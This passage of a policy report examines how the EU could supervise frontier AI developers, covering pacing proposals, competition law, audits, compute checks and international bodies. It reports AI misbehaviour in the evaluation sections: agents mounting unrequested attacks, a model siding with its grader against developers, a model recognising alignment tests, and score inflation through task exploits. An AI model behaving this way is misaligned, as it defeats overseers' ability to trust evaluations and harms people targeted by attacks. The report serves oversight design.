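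Agreements with other governments could also help. EASA relies on the American aviation regulator for part of its work under a treaty with the US, and joint AI teams could work under similar agreements. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and like-minded countries. An agreement with the UK could give European officials access to Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, but most of the other leading developers are in the US or China.

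### The call to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown that large groups of agents could mount attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

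His plan had three parts: (1) embedded evaluators, (2) common standards and limits on the speed of progress among companies in democratic countries, and (3) trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he still considered a pause in training infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

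According to Constantin, more than a thousand people at AI companies had already asked in July for a way to pace development. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Zuckerberg argued that each company was already responsible for moving at a safe speed, and that legal liability gave it an incentive to do so (The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

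Von der Leyen took up the phrase in her State of the Union speech on 16 September. She promised, without giving a date or naming companies, to invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She argued that if the people building the technology thought it was time to slow down, the EU should think so too (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

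Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). Two months later, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, briefed EU leaders at their first AI summit, in Dublin (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, 2026). No agreement to slow down had become public by early December. In those months, the Commission's formal questions put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic than the invitation did.

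### Would competition law allow a slowdown?

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor, so a slowdown works best if several companies commit to it. But competition law treats agreements between competitors to produce less as one of the most serious offences. Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies or permit them within narrow limits.

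*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, by Nicholas Felstead (2026) of the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines a scheme in which companies test models for dangerous abilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other companies stop developing similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk in the US depends on how firmly the companies commit. The terms that would make the scheme work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

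Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreed slowdown fits that description fairly well. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The table compares Felstead's view of US law with the likely position in the EU.

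| Arrangement | Risk under US law | Likely position under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low | Lawful if the companies really do decide independently |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate | Probably an agreement in practice, so it would need an exemption |
| The companies sign a pause agreement | High | A serious restriction, lawful only with an exemption |
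| The law requires all of them to pause | Mostly disappears | Article 101 does not apply to conduct that EU law compels |

To qualify for an exemption, the agreement must bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary, and leave substantial competition. Companies could argue that safer models are a form of progress and that everyone who uses AI gains from avoiding a catastrophe. They would find it harder to show that a joint slowdown was necessary, because a regulator could ask why they had not each spent more on safety first.

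Two earlier cases show that the Commission could either allow such an agreement or fine the companies involved. In 1999 it exempted from competition rules an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers to stop making their least energy-efficient machines, partly because of the environmental benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. A minimum safety standard looks more like the first case, while a cap on how fast each company can improve its models looks uncomfortably like the second.

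An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, because Article 101 also covers foreign agreements that have substantial effects in the EU. An invitation from von der Leyen would not protect them either. The Commission enforces Article 101 and can give companies informal guidance, but national courts can still hear claims for damages. A meeting would be safest if officials led it, published the agenda and limited the talks to test methods, incidents and safeguards, excluding release dates, prices and product plans.

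Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and prefer structured talks on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition pushes companies to take risks but asks why the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

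Amodei may be sincere and still benefit from a slowdown, so who sets the limits matters more than his motives. If the limits are set by law, companies do not need an exemption from Article 101, and outsiders can see and challenge the terms. EU law could set a limit for models sold in Europe, for example by requiring companies to finish a safety assessment before a model works on its successor. Legislation would take longer than a private agreement, but it would also bind companies that refused to join one.

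### Who would do the work, and who would gain?

The supply of experts is the most immediate constraint on approval and resident teams. If each approval took six people three months, Kumar and Manning's figure of 14 to 16 new models a year near the frontier would require about 23 full-time staff. Their median forecast for models above the Act's current threshold implies about 37 new models a year, which would require about 55 staff. Resident teams of six at a dozen companies would take 72 people, as many as the AI Office's safety and compliance teams had in July.

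Banks pay for ECB supervision through fees, and AI developers could do the same. Money would not solve the whole problem, because the companies compete for the same few experts. Chris Canal, who runs an AI evaluation firm, told Axios (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*) that British officials he worked with had several times left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less.

Job offers like these also make capture more likely, meaning that inspectors come to see things the company's way. The ECB tries to prevent this by rotating the heads of its teams every few years and usually choosing them from a different country than the bank they supervise. AI inspectors would need similar rotation and a waiting period before they could join a company they had supervised.

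Approval authorities can also depend too heavily on companies. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. EASA then reviewed the aircraft itself before letting it fly in Europe again. The EU would run a similar risk if AI companies had to supply most of the expertise for an approval.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that approval would cause delay. He called an approval agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues and a handicap against China, as Fortune (2026) reports. Queues are a real danger if an understaffed office has to approve every model above an outdated threshold. The danger is much smaller if the office has a short deadline and the threshold is updated as the frontier advances.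 Even then, Europeans would wait longer for useful models, including those that help defenders find security flaws.

Whether strict rules would protect incumbents depends on the proposal. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. An approval process has fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily, although a high threshold would exempt most start-ups. A slowdown raises a bigger concern because companies that are behind cannot catch up if everyone has to improve at the same limited speed. Requiring certain safety work before the next step would be fairer, because a company that did the work faster could still move ahead.

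Approval before release would be the easiest measure to defend under Article 114, the Act's main legal basis, because one European approval would keep 27 different national ones from dividing the single market. The Court of Justice has even upheld a ban on oral tobacco under this article. But in 2000 it struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did too little to improve how the market works. Approval of training runs, or inspection of models that nobody will sell, would have a weaker link to the market. Lawmakers might need a second legal basis for these measures, as the EU's rules for laboratories working with modified microorganisms rest on its environmental powers.

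Any of these measures must also be proportionate. The Court gives lawmakers considerable freedom on complex technical questions, but they must explain why a lighter measure would not be enough. A company could respond that the Commission has not yet announced any evaluation of a frontier model. If the Commission evaluates models and finds dangers that companies missed, or learns of them only after release, it will have a much stronger case for making companies wait before releasing a model.

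## How could a regulator check what developers say?

Most of what the AI Office knows about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. The company reports how much compute it used, how the model performed in tests and how well the safeguards work. The November open letter called for the EU to verify such claims itself and, according to Uuk, named compute use and evaluation results as examples. The EU would need the ability to verify claims even more under an approval scheme or with a resident team, because officials would base decisions on them.

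### Repeating the company's own tests

The simplest check is to rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and compare the scores. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect this to show whether the company ran its tests as described and whether it reported only the favourable results.

The regulator needs the same version of the model the developer used and the same "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that surround a model during a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) shows how much the setup matters. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget.

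Chance affects scores too. On 100 fresh tasks, a model that succeeds half the time will usually score somewhere between 40% and 60%. So if a regulator measures 55% where the company reported 48%, the difference is not suspicious.

A matching score suggests that the company reported its test honestly, but the test may still have been too easy or badly designed. To check for these flaws, the regulator needs testers who use their own methods.

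### How much access outside testers need

The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. It might be enough for a minor update.
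- With grey-box access, testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and get substantial information about how the company built and tested it. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- White-box access opens the whole model, and testers can retrain it. It might be appropriate when the decision to release depends on the result.

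Black-box testing can find a dangerous ability, but a test that finds none is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Testers who can retrain the model can check whether an ability that seems absent is only suppressed. Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most evaluators had black-box access at best. They also often had little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code now suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.

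Companies can also limit what outsiders investigate. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training because a model could start deceiving its developers partway through and learn to hide it before outsiders test the finished version. In one scenario from Apollo's experiments on an OpenAI model, a version from late in training sided with the test's grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. An evaluator would have needed access to both versions to see that change.

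### What a test cannot show

Failing to find an ability does not prove that a model lacks it. If a model can carry out a certain cyberattack once in every 50 attempts, testers who try 20 times will see no success about two times in three. An attacker who tries 300 times will almost certainly succeed. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where possible, and describing a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested.

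Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour from a model that suspects one is weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Apollo gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples.

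Cheating can also inflate scores. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 after reviewers threw out successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tasks. Finding the cheating required reading the transcripts, which takes more work as models take on longer tasks.

These checks get harder as models improve. The signs that GPT-5.5 had identified a possible test came from its written reasoning, so testers would lose some of their best evidence if that reasoning became less reliable. The Commission's November questions about models becoming harder to monitor are therefore also relevant to how far it can trust future evaluations.

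A regulator should give much more weight to a test that finds a danger than to one that does not, because the latter shows only that a particular team found nothing with the access, money and time it had.

### Checking compute against bills and electricity use

A large undeclared training run could produce a model that nobody outside the developer has assessed. Regulators still lack an independent technical way to verify how much compute a developer has used, but they can make a rough check using ordinary business records.

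The run in the earlier example used 20,000 chips for 52 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company's bills would show about 25 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would have used about 35 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 10,000 European households use in a year.

These records show that the chips could have performed at most about 9 × 10^25 operations, if they ran at full speed the whole time. If the company had declared only 9 × 10^24, just under the Act's threshold, it would have to explain what else the chips were doing. They might have been serving customers or running failed experiments, which do not count towards the total. Bills can reveal a large discrepancy, but they do not show what the chips computed.

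The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because it then keeps most of the records itself. Article 91 also directs the Commission's requests to the model's provider, so the AI Office would normally have to get cloud bills from the developer.

Brundage and colleagues describe stronger methods. Tamper-resistant logs could confirm that a company had not carried out any undisclosed runs above an agreed size. Eventually, chips might produce a signed record of what they had run, and inspectors could take sample chips apart to look for tampering. In January 2026, the researchers considered this last stage not yet feasible.

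The AI Office does not need anything so elaborate to apply the current threshold to the leading developers, because their training runs exceed it many times over. It would need much better records to enforce a limit on internal training or on the pace of development.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

An audit checks whether a company does what it says it does. If the company's Framework requires a test before release, an auditor can read the decision records and ask staff whether the company waited for the result. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company, because a public product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. They propose four levels of assurance.

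| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything deliberately hidden |
| 2 | Months; grey-box access, sample logs and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
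| 3 | Years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Only level 1 was ready when they wrote, but they recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 2 audits of a dozen developers would cost at least $12 million, which is little compared with the cost of a single large training run.

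The AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026)). Illinois will require something close to them from January 2028, when frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state law's framework requirements. Developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's legislators passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work* (2026)).

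The Illinois law has two weaknesses that the EU could avoid. Auditors check each company against its own framework, so a company with lax standards can pass easily. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The EU could require that the full report go to the AI Office, which could then question the company's standards as well as its compliance with them. Signatories could accept audits in a revised Code, but only an amendment to the AI Act could clearly bind every frontier developer.

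It also matters who pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Miles Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or letting companies pay for auditors but not choose them (MINT Research). Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also proposes a common fund financed by frontier companies. These arrangements would work better if the AI Office or another public body assigned the auditors, since companies could otherwise favour lenient ones.

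### What employees and customers can report

Employees may know things that testers would never find, such as a skipped evaluation or a manager who overruled the safety team. They can report them through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and Article 87 of the Act extends to their reports the EU's whistleblower directive, which bars employers from retaliating. But that protection works through member states' national laws, and an engineer in California probably could not rely on it.

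A tip is rarely proof, since the employee may have seen only part of what happened or may hold a grudge. But it can help the Office decide which document to request. Complaints from downstream companies can show how a model behaves in real products and whether its documentation is accurate, though these companies know little about how the model was trained.

Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding people who reveal undeclared compute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Rewards would attract some weak claims, but they could persuade well-paid staff to risk speaking up.

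### Whose standards would evaluators use?

Testers and auditors need common rules on what counts as a good evaluation. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose an EU task force to write and update them. They set out four criteria:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. Merely rephrasing questions can change a model's score.
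- An evaluation has external validity if its result predicts what happens outside the test. The paper criticises Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 for ignoring how cheaply users could remove the safeguards.
- Reproducibility means that repeating the evaluation with the same data, code and conditions gives consistent results.
- Portability means that other organisations can easily run the evaluation on their own equipment.

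The task force would also vet outside evaluators and audit the tests that companies and the AI Office run. It could sit within the Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies, or within the Advisory Forum, which can include industry experts. The Panel seems the better choice, because companies should not help decide who is fit to test them. The paper warns that slow hiring and bureaucracy could prevent the task force from keeping up with the technology, and that its standards might create a false sense of security.

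In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, published a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, according to Christoph (2026) in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. The standard requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation, but a company and its evaluator could still disagree about how much access is sufficient.

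NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies that includes the EU, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results, which are some of the areas where a regulator of frontier models most needs guidance.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are working mainly on standards for the Act's high-risk rules. Christoph reports that, as of February 2026, they aimed to publish these by late 2026. A harmonised standard for frontier models probably won't be ready soon.

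The AI Office could require a common format for test results. Christoph proposes that every Model Report state which model version the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. OpenAI's playbook recommends many of the same disclosures, so developers would struggle to call them unreasonable. A revised Code could include the format without waiting for a formal standard.

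A common format would record how a company tested its model, but not why it preferred one kind of error to another. The public taxonomy of value judgements that Martino Lena proposed in November 2026 would make companies explain such choices, including OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release, and the Office could draft a first version from documents companies have already published. A company could still state a principle and then ignore it, but auditors would have a specific statement to check.

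### Trade secrets and security

Companies have reasons to be careful about how much access they give evaluators. Evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design, and those who work for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

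Outside testing can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external partners had identified incidents in which a model acted beyond the intended limits of their tests. Evaluators who receive models with lowered safeguards should therefore have to follow containment rules as strict as the developer's.

Regulators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that Brundage leads, tested a small Google model in a hardware-protected area of Google's cloud called a secure enclave. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. MINT Research reports that the extra computing cost was put at under 5%, and that most of the expense came from legal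 agreements and code review.

The method tested in the pilot would not yet protect a regulator against a large developer determined to cheat. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped certify that the right program was running. The pilot also used a model that fitted on one chip, while the largest models need many.

Simpler precautions already work in other industries. In merger negotiations, companies let a small "clean team" examine confidential data under strict rules. AI evaluators could similarly sign confidentiality agreements and work on monitored computers at the developer's premises. The AI Office should generally prefer this to holding copies of the model weights itself, because a collection of the world's leading models would be an obvious target for spies.

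Because such precautions are available, trade secrets can justify controls on where and how testing takes place, but they seldom justify refusing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without adequate justification. The Commission can go further, since refusing it access to a model is already grounds for a fine.

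## Should another body do the supervising?

The Commission decides whether a frontier developer has broken the Act. It also wants to build up Europe's AI industry and protect European exports, so its decisions about American developers may never be purely technical. The EU could move supervision to an independent agency, or keep it in the Commission and give the testing to a specialist institute. Several governments want an international body.

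### Where the AI Office sits

The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital policy department, which reports to Virkkunen. The Office both regulates AI and promotes it. According to Uuk, it gave updates on its enforcement and innovation work when the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November 2026. Two days later, the AI Board heard from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, about getting industry to use more AI.

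The most important decisions, such as large fines, normally go to all 27 commissioners, including the one who negotiates trade. The Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but has no equivalent rule protecting the AI Office from commissioners' instructions.

### Does politics slow enforcement?

Trade negotiations can delay the Commission's enforcement, as a competition case shows. In September 2025, the Commission postponed a fine on Google's advertising business after the trade commissioner objected, according to press reports at the time. The EU was then trying to secure lower American tariffs on cars. Four days later, the Commission imposed the fine anyway, at €2.95 billion.

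No comparable episode has come to light under the AI Act. The Commission sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining its powers, and a staff shortage explains its later pace at least as well as politics does. But interference could be hard to spot, because the Commission does not have to explain why it has not opened a case. The Commission could also favour European companies, or appear to. An independent regulator could more easily rebut the charge that it targets American companies to help Mistral.

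The main case for the Commission is that it has the power to stand up to large developers. Its lawyers have already defended a multibillion-euro fine against Google in the EU's highest court. Developers also deal with the Commission over competition, data protection policy and public funding, so they cannot easily ignore it. If taking a model off the market would disrupt thousands of businesses, there is also a good argument for leaving that decision to commissioners, whom Parliament can question and can dismiss as a group.

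Formal independence does not guarantee firm enforcement either. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is independent by law and supervises many of the largest American technology companies under EU privacy rules. In 2023 it planned to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but not to fine it. Other national authorities objected, and the board on which they all sit made the Commission impose a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

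The EU could protect the Office's independence without moving it out of the Commission. The Commission's anti-fraud office, OLAF, is part of the Commission, but its head serves a single seven-year term, may not take instructions on investigations and can sue the Commission for threatening that independence. An AI Office set up the same way could open cases, order evaluations and publish its findings without a commissioner's consent. Commissioners would still decide on fines and withdrawals, but would have to explain publicly why they rejected the Office's advice.

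The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, so it could adopt much of this quickly, but a later Commission could undo the changes just as quickly. Only legislation would give the head of the Office secure protection.

### What an agency could decide

A separate agency would be further removed from politics, but EU law limits what it could do, following the *Meroni* judgment of 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won.

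The Court of Justice held that an institution could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", which it could supervise against objective criteria, and not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy. Delegating such discretion would move responsibility to a body outside the balance of power that the treaties set between institutions. For decades, this was a standard argument for keeping EU agencies largely advisory.

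The Court loosened the doctrine in 2014 in a case about ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. A 2012 law let ESMA ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) in an emergency. The UK argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed, for reasons that would matter to an AI agency:

- ESMA could act only if there was a threat to financial markets or stability with effects across borders, and national authorities had not dealt with it.
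- It had to consult other bodies and weigh specified factors.
- Its measures were temporary, and the courts could review them.

The Court also accepted that Article 114, the AI Act's main legal basis, could support an agency with binding powers over companies. An agency can therefore make difficult expert judgements, provided the law sets out when it may act and what it must consider.

The table gives a cautious reading of how the two judgments would apply to frontier AI.

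| Decision | Could an agency take it alone? | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents or test a model | Yes | ESMA's investigations of credit rating agencies |
| Fine a company for missing documents or refusing access | Yes, if the law sets the amounts closely enough | ESMA's fines on credit rating agencies |
| Restrict a model for a few months in an emergency | Probably, under tightly drawn conditions | ESMA's power over short selling |
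| Find a model's risk unacceptable and take it off the market | Doubtful under the Act as it stands | The Single Resolution Board, which needs the Commission's endorsement |
| Change the compute threshold | No, but it could draft the change | Technical standards that ESMA drafts and the Commission adopts |

The fourth decision is the difficult one because the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. Whoever orders a withdrawal is therefore partly making policy, which *Meroni* reserves for the EU institutions. Aviation avoids much of this problem because detailed specifications guide EASA's decisions on aircraft. If lawmakers set comparable limits for AI, an agency could apply them with much less legal risk.

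Alternatively, the agency could make decisions and the Commission could confirm them. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, works this way. The Commission normally has 24 hours to endorse or object to the discretionary parts of the Board's plans. In 2017 the Commission endorsed the plan for Spain's Banco Popular within hours. An AI agency set up this way could act quickly, and a commissioner who wanted to block a model's withdrawal from the market would have to do so openly.

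### Who would pay for an agency, and who wants one?

Developers could pay for an AI agency through fees, as drug companies do for most of the European Medicines Agency's budget. If the agency had 200 staff costing €150,000 each a year, and spent as much again on computing and outside testers, its annual budget would be €60 million, or €5 million for each of a dozen developers. That is 0.05% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

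Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission already charges the largest platforms a supervision fee, but it caps the fee based on their profits, so a platform that makes a loss can pay nothing. Several AI developers have large sales but even larger costs, so turnover or training compute would be a better basis for their fees. The method for calculating fees should also be set out in the right kind of legal act, because the EU's General Court annulled fees for Meta and TikTok in 2025 after the Commission used the wrong kind. Fees are a reason to change how supervision is funded, but since the Commission can collect them too, they are not in themselves a reason to create an agency.

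Parliament came closest to creating a separate body. The AI Office it proposed in June 2023 would have been an independent EU body with its own legal personality, although its tasks were mostly coordination and monitoring. A more recent proposal is Hungary's expert team, FAST, whose power to stop development would make the *Meroni* problem acute if the team sat outside the Commission. Uuk's summary of the November open letter includes no call for an agency.

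Setting up an agency would also take years. The Commission proposed the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021, Parliament and the Council adopted the law in 2024, and the authority is due to start supervising selected financial companies directly in 2028. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in early 2027 would take over supervision in mid-2033.

A new agency wouldn't automatically recruit better, either. EU agencies generally follow the same staff rules as the Commission, so it would face the same pay and nationality constraints unless lawmakers wrote an exception. Some of the AI Office's few specialists might also leave during the move. An agency may make sense once the law is more specific about acceptable risk, but for the next few years a more independent AI Office would deliver much of the benefit sooner.

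### An institute that tests but does not enforce

The UK's AI Security Institute, unlike the AI Office, has no law to enforce. It publishes research, gives away software for running evaluations, and tests models, often before release. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The institute is part of the government's technology department, so it is no more independent of ministers than the AI Office is of commissioners.

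Companies may be more open with scientists who cannot fine them, and researchers may prefer testing models to writing legal decisions. But the institute gets access only if companies agree, and that arrangement can be unreliable. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without the institute testing it first.

A European institute could avoid this weakness because the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model and can fine a developer that refuses them access. The institute's scientists would run the tests, and Commission officials would decide how to act on the results. *Meroni* would not be an obstacle, since the institute would make no binding decisions. The institute would need public money or pooled fees, though, because the Commission must consider experts' recent contracts with developers before appointing them.

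Chris Canal, whose evaluation firm has worked with the EU and British governments, described to Axios the kind of work such an institute would do. Researchers start with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons, then measure how much a model adds to an attacker's capabilities. This requires specialists in each threat as well as in AI, and few member states could assemble a full team alone.

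A network of national bodies could share the work. France created a national institute in 2025 by linking existing public bodies, without setting up a new legal entity. One country might specialise in cyberattacks and another in biology, and both could use the same test methods. This would be quicker than building a central institute, but national governments might hold back findings that their security services considered sensitive. Bede reports that Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister behind FAST, argued that Europe would be far more effective acting together than country by country. He is probably right when it comes to getting access to a handful of foreign developers. A small central institute with national partners seems the best arrangement.

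It is harder to decide what the institute would tell the AI Office. Companies would treat its scientists as inspectors and be less frank with them if it passed on everything, but officials might not hear about a dangerous model if it passed on nothing. The law could require the institute to report serious dangers at once but let it resolve minor flaws in a company's methods directly with the company.

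### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Call

Even independent European supervisors cannot see everything that happens in American and Chinese laboratories. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, with von der Leyen and leaders or ministers from 18 other countries among the first signatories. These countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. France, the UK, the United States and China were not on the initial list.

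*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three recommendations. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

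The last part is the most ambitious, because states would agree in advance what should trigger a meeting. But the signatories only issued a call, without saying who would make testing mandatory, which thresholds would count or what states would have to do at that meeting. The institution they describe could not stop a release.

Seven weeks later, France brought companies into a similar effort. On 9 November, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list that day. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. The declaration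 also gives NAAIMES, the network of government testing bodies, a role in making methods and results easier to compare.

This would help the AI Office, which has no common format for test results. The signatories also committed to complying strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. That adds little where the authorities have set none, and in the EU the companies must obey the law anyway. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French non-profit CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks a means of enforcement. The objection is fair, since the commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

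### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada wants a standing organisation. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts on 22 September and said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis.

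The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over banks or governments. Its members, who include American, Chinese and EU authorities, agree on standards, apply them under their own laws and review one another's progress. Every year it publishes a list of the world's most important banks, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital.

Countries could start using this model for AI without a treaty. But the financial board works through national regulators that already have strong powers, and few countries have an equivalent for frontier AI. The EU does, so the Commission could use an AI board's findings as grounds for an evaluation or a restriction. In a country with only voluntary rules, a developer could ignore the findings.

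Solomon's proposal also goes further than the Financial Stability Board, on which it is modelled, because that board does not examine individual banks. A board that tested AI models would need laboratories, secure computers and scarce experts, or would have to rely on bodies such as the UK institute. Solomon's description leaves open whether the board could delay a model's release.

The November open letter asked EU leaders to back the board. The board still did not exist on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

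| Initiative | Backers | What it would provide | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 20 countries and the Commission president at first | Possible institution for standards, verification and emergency meetings | None proposed |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society signatories at first | Common evaluation framework and public results | None beyond existing national law |
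| Technology Stability Board | Canada, with support from the groups behind the open letter | Evaluation of models before release | Not settled |

### The EU's diplomacy, and where Washington and Beijing stand

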